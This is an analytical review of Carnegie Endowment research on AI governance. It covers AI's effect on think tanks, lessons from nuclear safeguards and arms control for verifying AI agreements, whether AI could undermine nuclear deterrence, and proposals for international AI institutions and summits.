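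Carnegie also seems short of people who can test technical claims themselves. For example, a proposal that countries limit the size of AI training runs depends on whether inspectors could detect a hidden run, and a political scientist has to take an engineer's word for that. Policy researchers often ask outside experts, but they still have to decide which ones to believe. This is a bigger problem for papers on verification than for papers on alliances or public opinion.

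Some of the AI researchers might answer that a think tank does not need to copy an AI laboratory, because many engineers already understand the models and far fewer people can turn their findings into a policy that a minister might adopt. The argument is reasonable for a group this small, but it would be stronger if the program had one or two resident researchers who could tell when an engineer was wrong.

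### How Baer expects AI to change Carnegie's research

Baer thinks AI could help with the shortage of quantitative skills. In his August 2026 essay, he offers five tentative guesses, which he calls "emergent intuitions", about how AI might change Carnegie and similar institutions. He writes as a manager and gives no data on how Carnegie's staff use AI now.

Baer expects Carnegie to publish less. He disagrees with some funders, who have begun to assume that a report that used to take six months should now take much less time. He thinks Carnegie will have the least reason to do the work that AI speeds up most, such as summarizing what people already know, and that finding an original answer to a hard question takes longer.

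Scholars would then spend less time gathering facts and more time improving ideas, often in small workshops. They would also have to guide busy officials through a glut of information. Baer thinks almost every major report will need an op-ed, and that short videos and media appearances will matter more. He expects successful experts to be "charismatic intellectuals", and admits that Carnegie has not usually hired for this. Carnegie had already moved some way in that direction in its 2025 advertisement, which sought people who could craft narratives.

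Baer's most concrete suggestions are about data. A single researcher with AI tools can now do analysis that used to require programmers or a large team. He imagines a searchable archive of statements by every EU foreign ministry from 1998 to 2024, translated into English and coded by 200 terms. Researchers could also combine economic, climate and corruption data for the 50 largest economies, or run a simulation thousands of times to estimate how a nuclear crisis might escalate.

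Baer warns that Carnegie would need to train its staff substantially and change how it frames, edits and checks research. AI makes it easier to produce a statistical result than to know whether it is sound. For example, a simulation of nuclear escalation would still depend on someone's guesses about how leaders behave, however many times a researcher ran it. Training would help political scientists question those guesses, but Carnegie might also need to hire people with more quantitative experience.

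Baer's last guess is that Carnegie, which now gives away nearly all of its research, will consider keeping some of it private. AI models can repeat a paper's findings without its caveats or its author's name, and an official who learns something from a chatbot is less likely to call the scholar who discovered it. Carnegie might therefore save some findings for private briefings and build data sets that nobody else has. Baer does not recommend this, and recognizes that it would make Carnegie more like a private intelligence service working for the public good. It would also make the quality of the research harder for outsiders to judge.

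The essay raises a problem for junior staff. Baer believes people become experts by writing, yet he expects AI to replace many of the summaries and explainers that young researchers can practice on. Senior scholars such as Bateman and Levite built their expertise before these tools existed. If Carnegie publishes fewer simple pieces, it will have to find another way to train the research analysts and Gaither fellows who might one day replace them.

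## What do nuclear specialists contribute to AI questions?

Carnegie's nuclear specialists study how governments could check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, and how AI might affect nuclear deterrence. They have mostly warned against copying nuclear institutions for AI agreements. Two scholars in Carnegie's technology program have argued that AI is unlikely to let one country disarm another, and much of the research behind that argument came from nuclear specialists at Carnegie and elsewhere.

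Much of the writing on agreements comes from Ankit Panda, a senior fellow in the nuclear program. The Carnegie Endowment pages for Corey Hinderstein and George Perkovich list no publications on AI. But *Cultivating Confidence*, a book Hinderstein edited in 2010, is useful here because its subtitle separates monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a state is doing, verification means judging whether that evidence fits the state's promises, and enforcement means responding if it doesn't. An AI agreement could succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another.

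### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. These checks, known as safeguards, begin with a country declaring what nuclear material it has and where. Panda explained in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. The IAEA can therefore define a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

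The next step is accounting. Each plant records what it receives and ships, and measures its stock at intervals. The agency then looks for a gap:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should then have 110 kilograms. If inspectors find 109, the missing kilogram could mean theft or imprecise measurement. The problem grows with the size of the plant. At a plant that handles a ton of plutonium, a 1 percent error is 10 kilograms, which is more than a significant quantity.

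Inspectors test the records by weighing and sampling material and by checking seals and cameras for signs that someone has moved it since the last visit. They aim to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon, which means within about a month for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium.

Accounting can't reveal material that a country never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons program alongside its declared nuclear activities. The IAEA responded with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places. Each country decides whether to join. The agency's board can report a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't punish anyone itself.

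### Applying the same steps to AI

Safeguards for AI would need something to count, and the usual candidate is the specialized chips that train and run AI models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), which discusses what AI policy could learn from arms control, says chips are suitable because a large training cluster has thousands of them in a building that uses a lot of power, and because they come from a concentrated supply chain. Daley is the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University.

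It is harder to say how many chips matter. Panda argued that computing power has no clear equivalent of the significant quantity, because a model's danger also depends on its data, training methods and design. Training methods keep improving, so a future training run could stay under a legal limit and still produce the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Daley added that some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, without further training.

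Accounting fits AI even less well. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, stored as a file. Stolen plutonium leaves a shortage in the plant's records, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so no inventory of files or chips would show a loss. Counting chips could show that a country is able to train a powerful model, but not whether it has done so or who else has a copy.

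Inspectors would therefore have to look at the training itself, and they could hardly do that without learning secrets. Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. To check compliance, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. The answers could also show how a company trains its best models and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power.

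Each country would then restrict access to protect its secrets. The restrictions would leave more doubt about whether that country was complying, so the other would demand more access. Daley expects better AI to intensify this cycle, since analysts could use it to infer more from the same records.

One remedy is to separate evidence of compliance from other information. Chips might, for example, produce cryptographic proof of how a company had used them, without disclosing the training process. Daley thinks it is unproven whether such a system could withstand a hostile government. It would also have to work quickly, because once a forbidden model exists, someone may already have copied it.

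### An IAEA for AI

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports that by mid-2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had both proposed an international AI agency like the IAEA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also pointed to the IAEA as an example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

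Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, supports creating an international agency for AI modeled on the IAEA, and thinks that computing power resembles nuclear material more than many people believe. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* describes an agency with a highly international staff and a reputation for establishing facts without taking sides. But he wrote it in June 2025, during the bombing of Iran, and admitted that a good reputation had not been enough. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran's nuclear program, yet the bombing went ahead. The agency had done well at monitoring and verification but had no control over enforcement.

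Carnegie's nuclear scholars have been more skeptical. Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, a Stanton Fellow in the nuclear program, criticized the comparison in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026. In an extract in Carnegie's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026*, they point out that the founders of the nuclear order started with the bomb and designed institutions for it. They think AI's leaders are instead starting with the institutions and trying to make AI fit them. They also believe this approach hides how fragile the nuclear institutions are. The same newsletter reported a new example of that fragility. Russia and China had just ended a Security Council mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran.

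In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of Panda's podcast, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that Altman had also suggested a domestic approach, an AI version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear plants.

A further objection is that an AI treaty, like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would need a bargain that appeals to the leading countries, those close behind them and those with little AI of their own. Panda calls this a tall task. Private companies are another difficulty because they design, make and distribute most of the world's AI chips, whereas governments have always controlled the nuclear material in weapons programs.

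Critics outside Carnegie go further. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so different from nuclear technology that policy built on the comparison is bound to be flawed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons also argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

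In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from the nuclear, security and AI fields. Several said that the US government ran the Manhattan Project in secret but is not the main builder of today's AI. Participants also noted that the effects of nuclear weapons are fairly well understood, while the risks of AI are uncertain and keep changing. They doubted that a full AI counterpart to the nonproliferation system was possible, but some saw room for voluntary commitments, regular expert talks and small agreements. Other Carnegie authors have proposed a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no single body in charge.

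These objections are convincing reasons not to copy the IAEA, but AI policy may still have something to learn from nuclear inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists problems that AI treaties would probably share with nuclear ones, such as restricting companies as well as governments and tracking dual-use equipment across a whole country. A lack of verification has undermined at least one treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024).

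Inspectors could also borrow from other treaties. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, proposed an organization modeled partly on the chemical weapons ban's enforcement body, which involves industry, and partly on the worldwide sensor network that detects nuclear tests. It would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse a country with a powerful protector. This approach suits AI better than material accounting does, though power use alone can't show what a data center is computing.

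Panda sees verification as one area where nuclear experience does help. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon complain that AI researchers often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks civilian material inside a country, while arms control lets states check one another's compliance with negotiated limits. Arms control can involve very intrusive inspections, as under the US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or rely only on distant sensors. Daley's agreement on training runs would be arms control, even if its inspectors counted chips the way the IAEA counts plutonium.

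Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. In the 1963 test ban talks, for example, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that no seismologist had worked out either number. Each reflected how much doubt a government would accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

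Governments would face the same choice over AI. Levite's standard for tampering with technology products would allow some doubt, since it requires only that no one could count on going undetected. A government that feared losing an AI race permanently might insist on much more certainty.

Panda and McKeon want technical experts to start work before politicians are ready for an agreement, and they propose an exchange among verification experts. In an encouraging nuclear precedent, an international group of scientists developed and tested methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the work took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

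### Could AI end mutual assured destruction?

Nuclear expertise applies more directly to deterrence. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) asked whether AI could let a country attack a nuclear rival without suffering devastating retaliation. Neither made a career in nuclear policy; Nikita Lalwani is a lawyer who worked on technology competition with China at the White House. For the essay and a long interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they relied on work by nuclear specialists such as Thomas MacDonald, who used to work at Carnegie, and James Acton.

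Mutual assured destruction depends on each side having a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. This limits how far a stronger country can push a weaker one. The US economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants. AI could remove that limit if it helped a country find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons, shoot down any that survived, or cut the rival's leaders off from their forces.

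Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar hardly works through seawater, the ocean is vast and noisy, and submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes, and underwater drones could extend the search. But covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and rivals could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed even one submarine could fail.

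China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. Finding them is a better task for AI, because the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. An attacker would need to narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard with nuclear warheads. The defender could respond cheaply and without advanced AI by putting nets over roads, building decoys or driving the trucks faster.

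Missile defenses would have less than 30 minutes to track and hit perhaps hundreds of missiles traveling at 20 times the speed of sound. AI might distinguish real warheads from decoys and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But AI would need good data on the decoys, and rivals could hide that data or stage misleading tests. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a country from smuggling a bomb into a port.

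Command systems are the hardest part to assess, because AI could greatly improve cyberattacks on them. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States lie at least 700 meters underground. An attacker would have to disable most of the system at once, using software it could never safely test on the real target. Even then, retaliation might follow. British submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack destroys the country.

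The argument rests mainly on the need for an attacker to overcome every obstacle within the same few hours, without a rehearsal. A president would have to stake the country's survival on an AI system having found every weapon. Some strategists think destroying most of a rival's arsenal would still be worthwhile, because losing two cities is very different from losing 20. This doctrine, called damage limitation, has long been US policy. Winter-Levy says that most academic specialists reject this view, and that technology can't determine how much damage a country would accept.

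The essay is most open to challenge on timing. Most of the defenses it describes work only if the defender has time to adopt them. Winter-Levy recognizes that if AI advances faster than rivals can adapt, they could be exposed for a while. The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy tracked them fairly well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s. A breakthrough in analyzing existing intelligence would be especially dangerous because the other side might not know about it. Pimpale (2026) argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think armed forces would still adopt new technology slowly, but they want governments to take that possibility seriously.

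### AI in nuclear command systems

A nuclear war could start by mistake even if deterrence holds. James Acton's *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) describes one way this might happen. Some satellites and radars serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and nonnuclear weapons can increasingly threaten them, even far from the fighting. An early-warning satellite, for example, can detect nuclear missiles and also help defend against conventional ones. If an enemy attacked the satellite to win a conventional battle, the country that owned it might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. AI-assisted cyberattacks could create the same confusion.

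Fear of AI could be dangerous even if it is exaggerated. A government that believes its missiles are easy to find might build more warheads, let lower-ranking officers launch them or remove steps from its launch procedures. Horowitz (2026) expects the countries least confident in their second-strike forces to be the most likely to integrate AI in ways that speed up escalation. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore advise officials to be careful when talking about racing to build a decisive AI weapon.

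Participants in the federation's roundtable identified eight uses for AI in a nuclear force, from predicting when equipment will need repair to advising a president during an attack. They considered research uses less risky and worried most about using AI to advise on decisions. One panelist valued the slowness of human communication because it gives leaders time to back down.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons, according to Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A US defense law for fiscal year 2025 also calls for keeping a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because governments have no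 agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to it. A president with ten minutes to decide could satisfy the principle by approving whatever the software recommended. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called on every nuclear-armed country to review its systems for such dangers.

Panda focuses on the people who run these systems. The United States vets everyone who works with its nuclear weapons, and Panda thinks that as AI spreads into command systems, this vetting should cover how people behave when they work with AI. The Cuban Missile Crisis became so dangerous partly because of misperception, poor communication and badly run organizations. An AI model that works as intended would not correct those faults, and a military rushing to deploy it might skip the tests.

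Nuclear specialists disagree about whether to put these questions on the diplomatic agenda. Lindsay Rand, writing for Carnegie's nuclear program, warned against it in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024). The case for trying has grown stronger since then, because there is so little nuclear diplomacy left to disrupt. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that countries might now find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI issues.

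## What has Carnegie proposed for international AI institutions?

Three Carnegie publications from 2024 propose or criticize international institutions for AI. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argued that several overlapping bodies would have to share the work. A larger group, which Carnegie convened with the University of Oxford, proposed two separate reports on AI's risks. Raluca Csernatoni complained that AI summits were producing ceremony instead of rules. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a forum for governments, but it did not adopt the most distinctive proposal, that governments help write the UN's scientific reports.

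### Why not a single agency?

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) thought the search for a single institution, such as the "IAEA for AI" that Altman and Guterres had supported in 2023, had faded within a year. They thought one body could not handle AI because the problems it raises and the actors involved are too varied, and relations between the major powers are too poor.

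"Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence" describes the likely outcome as a regime complex, a group of separate institutions that work on the same problem without any one being in charge of the others, rather than a single global institution. Climate change already has a regime complex. Governments negotiate under a UN convention, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the science, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects in poorer countries, and a coalition of large cities makes its own plans.

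Klein and Patrick thought this would let governments work on several AI problems at once and choose different members for each task. All UN members might discuss general principles, for example, while a few countries with similar values agreed on stricter rules. Companies could be full members of some bodies. Governments could also start with voluntary commitments, which matters because Klein and Patrick thought treaties would be impossible on many AI issues in the short and medium term.

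### Four jobs and the models for them

Klein and Patrick divided the work into four functions and expected several bodies to share each one. They also examined existing institutions that people had suggested as models.

| Function | Main models examined | What Klein and Patrick expected or suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Shared scientific understanding | The IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer | A new permanent body, probably built on the AI safety report that governments commissioned in 2023 |
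| Standards | UN agencies for aviation and shipping; the Financial Action Task Force | General principles through the UN and stricter standards in smaller groups |
| Access to benefits | Global health funds; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Help for poorer countries, with moderate conditions |
| Collective security | The IAEA; export control groups; the Financial Stability Board | Codes of conduct, voluntary steps to build trust, and early warning of crises |

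The IPCC is an appealing model because it reports on the science without telling governments what to do. But its assessments come out only every six to seven years, and a report on AI would be badly out of date by then. Klein and Patrick suggested splitting the subject among separate panels, warning governments of new dangers in real time, and keeping a public register of advances in civilian AI. They left open how much influence companies should have. A panel would need companies' information and probably their help with the writing, but governments might want final approval of a report that would guide regulation.

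For standards, Klein and Patrick preferred to have existing agencies write rules for AI in their own fields, such as health or aviation, because AI is useful in almost every field and one agency could hardly write all the rules. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, could keep a register of national AI laws. The UN's aviation agency is still an attractive model because it has some power: it audits whether countries carry out its rules, and all its members are expected to close their airspace to an airline that breaks them.

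Klein and Patrick expected standards that every country could accept to be weak. Smaller groups could go further, as the G7 did in 1989 when it set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. The task force rates countries' laws and has no formal power to punish anyone, but banks tend to avoid the countries it blacklists. A similar body for AI could steer companies away from countries with lax rules. They also saw that rival groups, such as one led by China, might copy the method, and that poorer countries might resent it.

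Klein and Patrick compared two models for giving countries access to AI. Gavi helps poorer countries buy vaccines, and a similar fund for AI could let each country decide how to spend the money. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers civilian nuclear technology only to countries that accept safeguards. Klein and Patrick expected an arrangement for AI to fall somewhere between the two. Strict conditions worked for nuclear technology because countries had no other supplier, but a government that disliked American terms for AI could turn to China.

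Security was the hardest function. Klein and Patrick doubted that an IAEA-style agency would work, for reasons similar to Ankit Panda's. Export controls might work for advanced chips but less well for AI models, and they could drive China to form its own alliances. The major powers could start with confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce mistrust like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington. For the risk of human extinction from AI, Klein and Patrick suggested learning from the countries that track asteroids together, even though a large impact is very unlikely.

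They ranked the functions by how soon governments could make progress. They put science first because it is relatively technical, and expected standards to take longer. They thought access would be contentious and broad agreement on security would be the most difficult, though joint preparation for crises might be easier. This order has proved fairly accurate. A UN scientific panel had published its first report by July 2026, but governments had not yet begun talks on common safeguards, which Guterres requested that November.

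### Does a regime complex cure fragmentation?

A skeptic could object that "regime complex" is only a euphemism for fragmentation, because many bodies were already issuing AI principles by 2024 and giving them a collective name does not make them cooperate.

Klein and Patrick accept much of this. They write that when no one is in charge, institutions can duplicate one another's work, leave gaps and make it hard to hold governments to account. Governments can take a question to whichever body is likely to give them the answer they want, or set up a rival body. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disputes between major powers there badly fragmented the rules.

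They argue that some fragmentation is inevitable because no authority has the power and legitimacy to run a single system. Governments that expect it can limit the damage by negotiating shared principles early and including rivals in some of the talks, as the United Kingdom did when it invited China to its AI summit in 2023. Thinking in terms of a regime complex also breaks a huge problem into parts that governments can manage.

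Klein and Patrick's suggestions for reporting and review are more useful than their call for shared principles. They observe that governments and international bodies already agree that AI should be "ethical", "trustworthy" and "safe", and that this agreement hides large differences in their laws. Another declaration in the same words would change little. Countries could instead report their AI rules to a common register and examine one another's records, as they do on human rights at the UN. This would not force anyone to cooperate, but it would make contradictions and gaps easier to find.

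*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) found that many of the trade-offs between one central institution and several bodies depend on how well governments design the central one. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* favors expanding the distributed system over consolidating it, so that as many of the necessary participants as possible are involved. Klein and Patrick take a similar but less enthusiastic position, describing a regime complex as likely and workable but admitting that it is inelegant.

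### Two reports on AI's risks

The Oxford collaboration took up the first of the four functions, shared scientific understanding. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio led the report, and an interim version came out in May 2024. The UN was planning its own scientific panel. In July 2024, Carnegie and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a private workshop on how the two efforts should fit together.

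*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) has 24 authors, including Jon Bateman and Scott Singer of Carnegie's technology program. According to a note, they do not all agree with every point.

They thought Bengio's team had achieved a lot in a short time, but that the report had limits as a basis for global agreement. It covered only the risks of advanced, general-purpose AI, and Ireland's representative objected that the tone was too negative. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the British government alone set the procedures. Bengio's team also relied on published sources, although companies keep much of the best evidence private.

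The group argued that no single report could fix all these problems, because the remedies conflict. Governments are more likely to accept findings they helped write, but their involvement slows the work and lets political interests shape the text. For example, critics have accused the IPCC of making its forecasts too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Independent scientists can work faster and discuss uncertain dangers more freely, but governments can more easily ignore their findings.

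Pouget and colleagues compared three models for the UN:

| Body | What governments do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Approve the summary line by line | Slow and increasingly politicized |
| Biodiversity platform (IPBES) | Help set the scope and approve summaries, usually in less detail | Less consistent and less useful for policy |
| UN committee on atomic radiation (UNSCEAR) | Supply data and review drafts, without approving the reports | Suits a stable science with few countries involved |

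The group wanted the UN to aim for something like the IPCC, though it admitted that this might be too ambitious. Scientists and officials would spend several years producing a broad report together on AI's benefits and dangers. The process itself would be valuable, because officials who had argued over the findings would know the subject and one another when they came to negotiate.

A second report would cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text and publish it at least once a year, and governments' role might be limited to endorsing the questions it addresses. The report would continue Bengio's work, but with a permanent host, steady funding and participants from more countries.

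Choosing the home was difficult. Pouget and colleagues assessed three candidates on competence, independence, inclusiveness and ability to withstand political disputes:

- The network of national AI safety institutes had technical experts and was unlikely to split over politics, but it was small and mostly rich.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had long experience of producing annual reports, but its 38 members are mostly wealthy and aligned with the West.
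- The International Science Council, a nongovernmental organization, was the most independent and had wide membership, but it would need outside money.

The group considered the participation of the leading AI countries an absolute minimum, so China's absence from both the safety institutes' network and the OECD was a serious weakness. The group did not pick a best option.

The two reports would be separate but support each other. The UN could formally request the expert report each year and use it as evidence, and some of the same scientists could work on both. But the experts could publish without waiting for the UN or making their findings agree with its own. The group's precedent was the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, which influenced the UN without any formal tie to it.

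### What the UN built

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region. According to the UN, they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. This is roughly the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues had advised against, because they feared that a purely scientific process inside the UN would give AI's risks too little attention and waste the UN's ability to bring governments together.

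Parts of the design match the group's advice. The Panel's preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, covers seven subjects, so it is much broader than the safety report. Fudan University describes the Panel's task as recording where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. The group had also wanted a report that was relevant to policy without favoring any particular policy.

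The UN involves governments in another way. They take part before and after the drafting, but scientists control the text. Finlay (2026) points out in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that all 193 member states created the Panel by resolution. Governments then hear its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum that first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to a UN statement reproduced on Longterm Wiki, the Panel will report annually and the next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027.

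The UN probably made the better choice. Pouget and colleagues put an IPCC cycle at five to seven years, so a similar process that began in 2025 would have reported between 2030 and 2032. The drawback is that governments can disown the Panel's findings more easily than they could disown text their own officials had approved. The Panel has published only one preliminary report, so it is too early to know how often they will.

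Guterres said the Dialogue would begin to turn the science into shared action (United Nations, 2026). Its formal mandate is only to discuss cooperation and share good practice, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Klein and Patrick thought a regime complex would lack a coordinator, and this mandate does not provide one.

The Dialogue did bring in more countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion of AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This is hard to take literally, since all 193 UNESCO members had adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. But many governments with little AI of their own had been absent from the summits and the G7's talks.

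The second report also continued, as the *International AI Safety Report*. Klein and Patrick had expected it to grow into the permanent scientific body, but the UN set up a separate one.

There are therefore two reports, as Pouget and colleagues wanted, but they differ less than the group planned. Independent experts write both, though one covers a wider range of subjects. The reports also share a leader, since Bengio co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the ITU. Overlapping experts were one of the group's suggestions for coordination, but when the same person helps lead both reports, governments have less reason to treat agreement between them as independent confirmation.

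### Csernatoni's case against summits

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Csernatoni (2024) described a competition among states, international organizations and companies to set the rules for AI, and saw the growing number of high-level summits as a symptom of it. She used the phrase "AI summit pageantry" to describe leaders attending these summits and signing declarations that placed few obligations on them.

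Csernatoni's main examples were the first two summits in the series. At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments acknowledged serious risks from AI. At Seoul in 2024, 16 large companies promised to publish their plans for managing such risks. She considered both useful first steps, but neither produced enforceable rules or a binding agreement to pause high-risk development. She argued that voluntary rules let companies choose which ones to follow.

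She wanted each institution to specialize. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technology and press for binding treaties. The Council of Europe would continue its work on AI and human rights, and the UN would concentrate on unequal access to AI between countries. Formal coordination would keep them from duplicating one another's work.

Csernatoni disagrees with Klein and Patrick most about binding rules. Klein and Patrick would accept voluntary agreements for years because they think governments won't ratify much else. Csernatoni fears that voluntary agreements will replace binding ones.

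One of her examples suggests that binding rules are not enough. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first legally binding AI treaty, yet she calls its language vague and notes that it has no robust way to report on compliance or enforce it. Voluntary commitments may be more useful than a treaty like this if outsiders can check whether they are kept.

She also gives the summits too little credit. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, which introduces a paper led by Oxford researchers, the AI policy research institute IAPS credits the summits with the Bletchley Declaration, the companies' promises at Seoul and Bengio's report. It attributes these results to the summits' unusual format, regular schedule and ability to win concrete commitments from governments and industry. But IAPS agrees that the summits can't continue to be improvised. Bengio's report is the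 best evidence of the summits' value, because it outlasted the meeting that commissioned it and did not need a treaty.

### After Bletchley and Seoul

Csernatoni predicted that the Paris summit of February 2025 would play down safety in favor of economic growth. The summits' names shifted away from safety, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to France's AI Action Summit and India's AI Impact Summit in 2026. The three achievements that IAPS lists also fit the prediction, since they all began at the earlier summits in Bletchley Park or Seoul.

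The India summit moved further from Csernatoni's plan. It emphasized development, which Nidhi Singh welcomed, but this was similar to the task Csernatoni had given to the UN. That November, the UN took up the task she had given to the summits when it co-hosted a summit on AI safety in Barbados, where Guterres called for common safety measures. The summits and the UN have found separate roles, but these are nearly the reverse of the ones she proposed.

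India also showed how a regime complex works. Klein and Patrick had expected governments to work in broad forums and narrow coalitions at the same time. India did both when it signed Pax Silica, a US-led declaration mainly about semiconductors, on the last day of its own summit, which was open to a wide range of countries.

Jeffrey Prescott has since made a complaint similar to Csernatoni's at Carnegie. He wrote of a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that Washington, Beijing and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action.

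### A global framework within a year?

On September 15, 2026, Carnegie scheduled an online discussion of whether the UN, or anyone else, could provide safeguards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Patrick was to talk with Singer and Lucia Velasco, co-director of the Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab. The announcement, Carnegie Endowment's *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (2026), named the rivalry between the United States and China and the concentration of AI in competing private companies as obstacles to the UN's ambitions.

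Klein and Patrick had described both obstacles in March 2024. The UN had since added a panel and a forum, but the program Patrick directs was still asking who should lead. The event was also to consider smaller powers, local governments and companies, in keeping with the idea of a regime complex in which many actors share the work.

Guterres responded for the UN ten weeks later, at the end of the Barbados summit on November 23, by asking member states to start discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica, he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety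 safeguards within a year* (2026) reported a one-year deadline.

The proposal fits the regime complex better than the single agency that Guterres had supported in 2023. Tan Huiting (2026) reported in Chinese for Xinhua that he said at the summit there was no single model for dealing with AI risks. The framework would provide the shared foundation that Klein and Patrick thought a regime complex needed from the start, and testing methods would be more useful than another list of desirable qualities. But Klein and Patrick also think standards that every UN member can accept are likely to be the weakest that any major power will tolerate.

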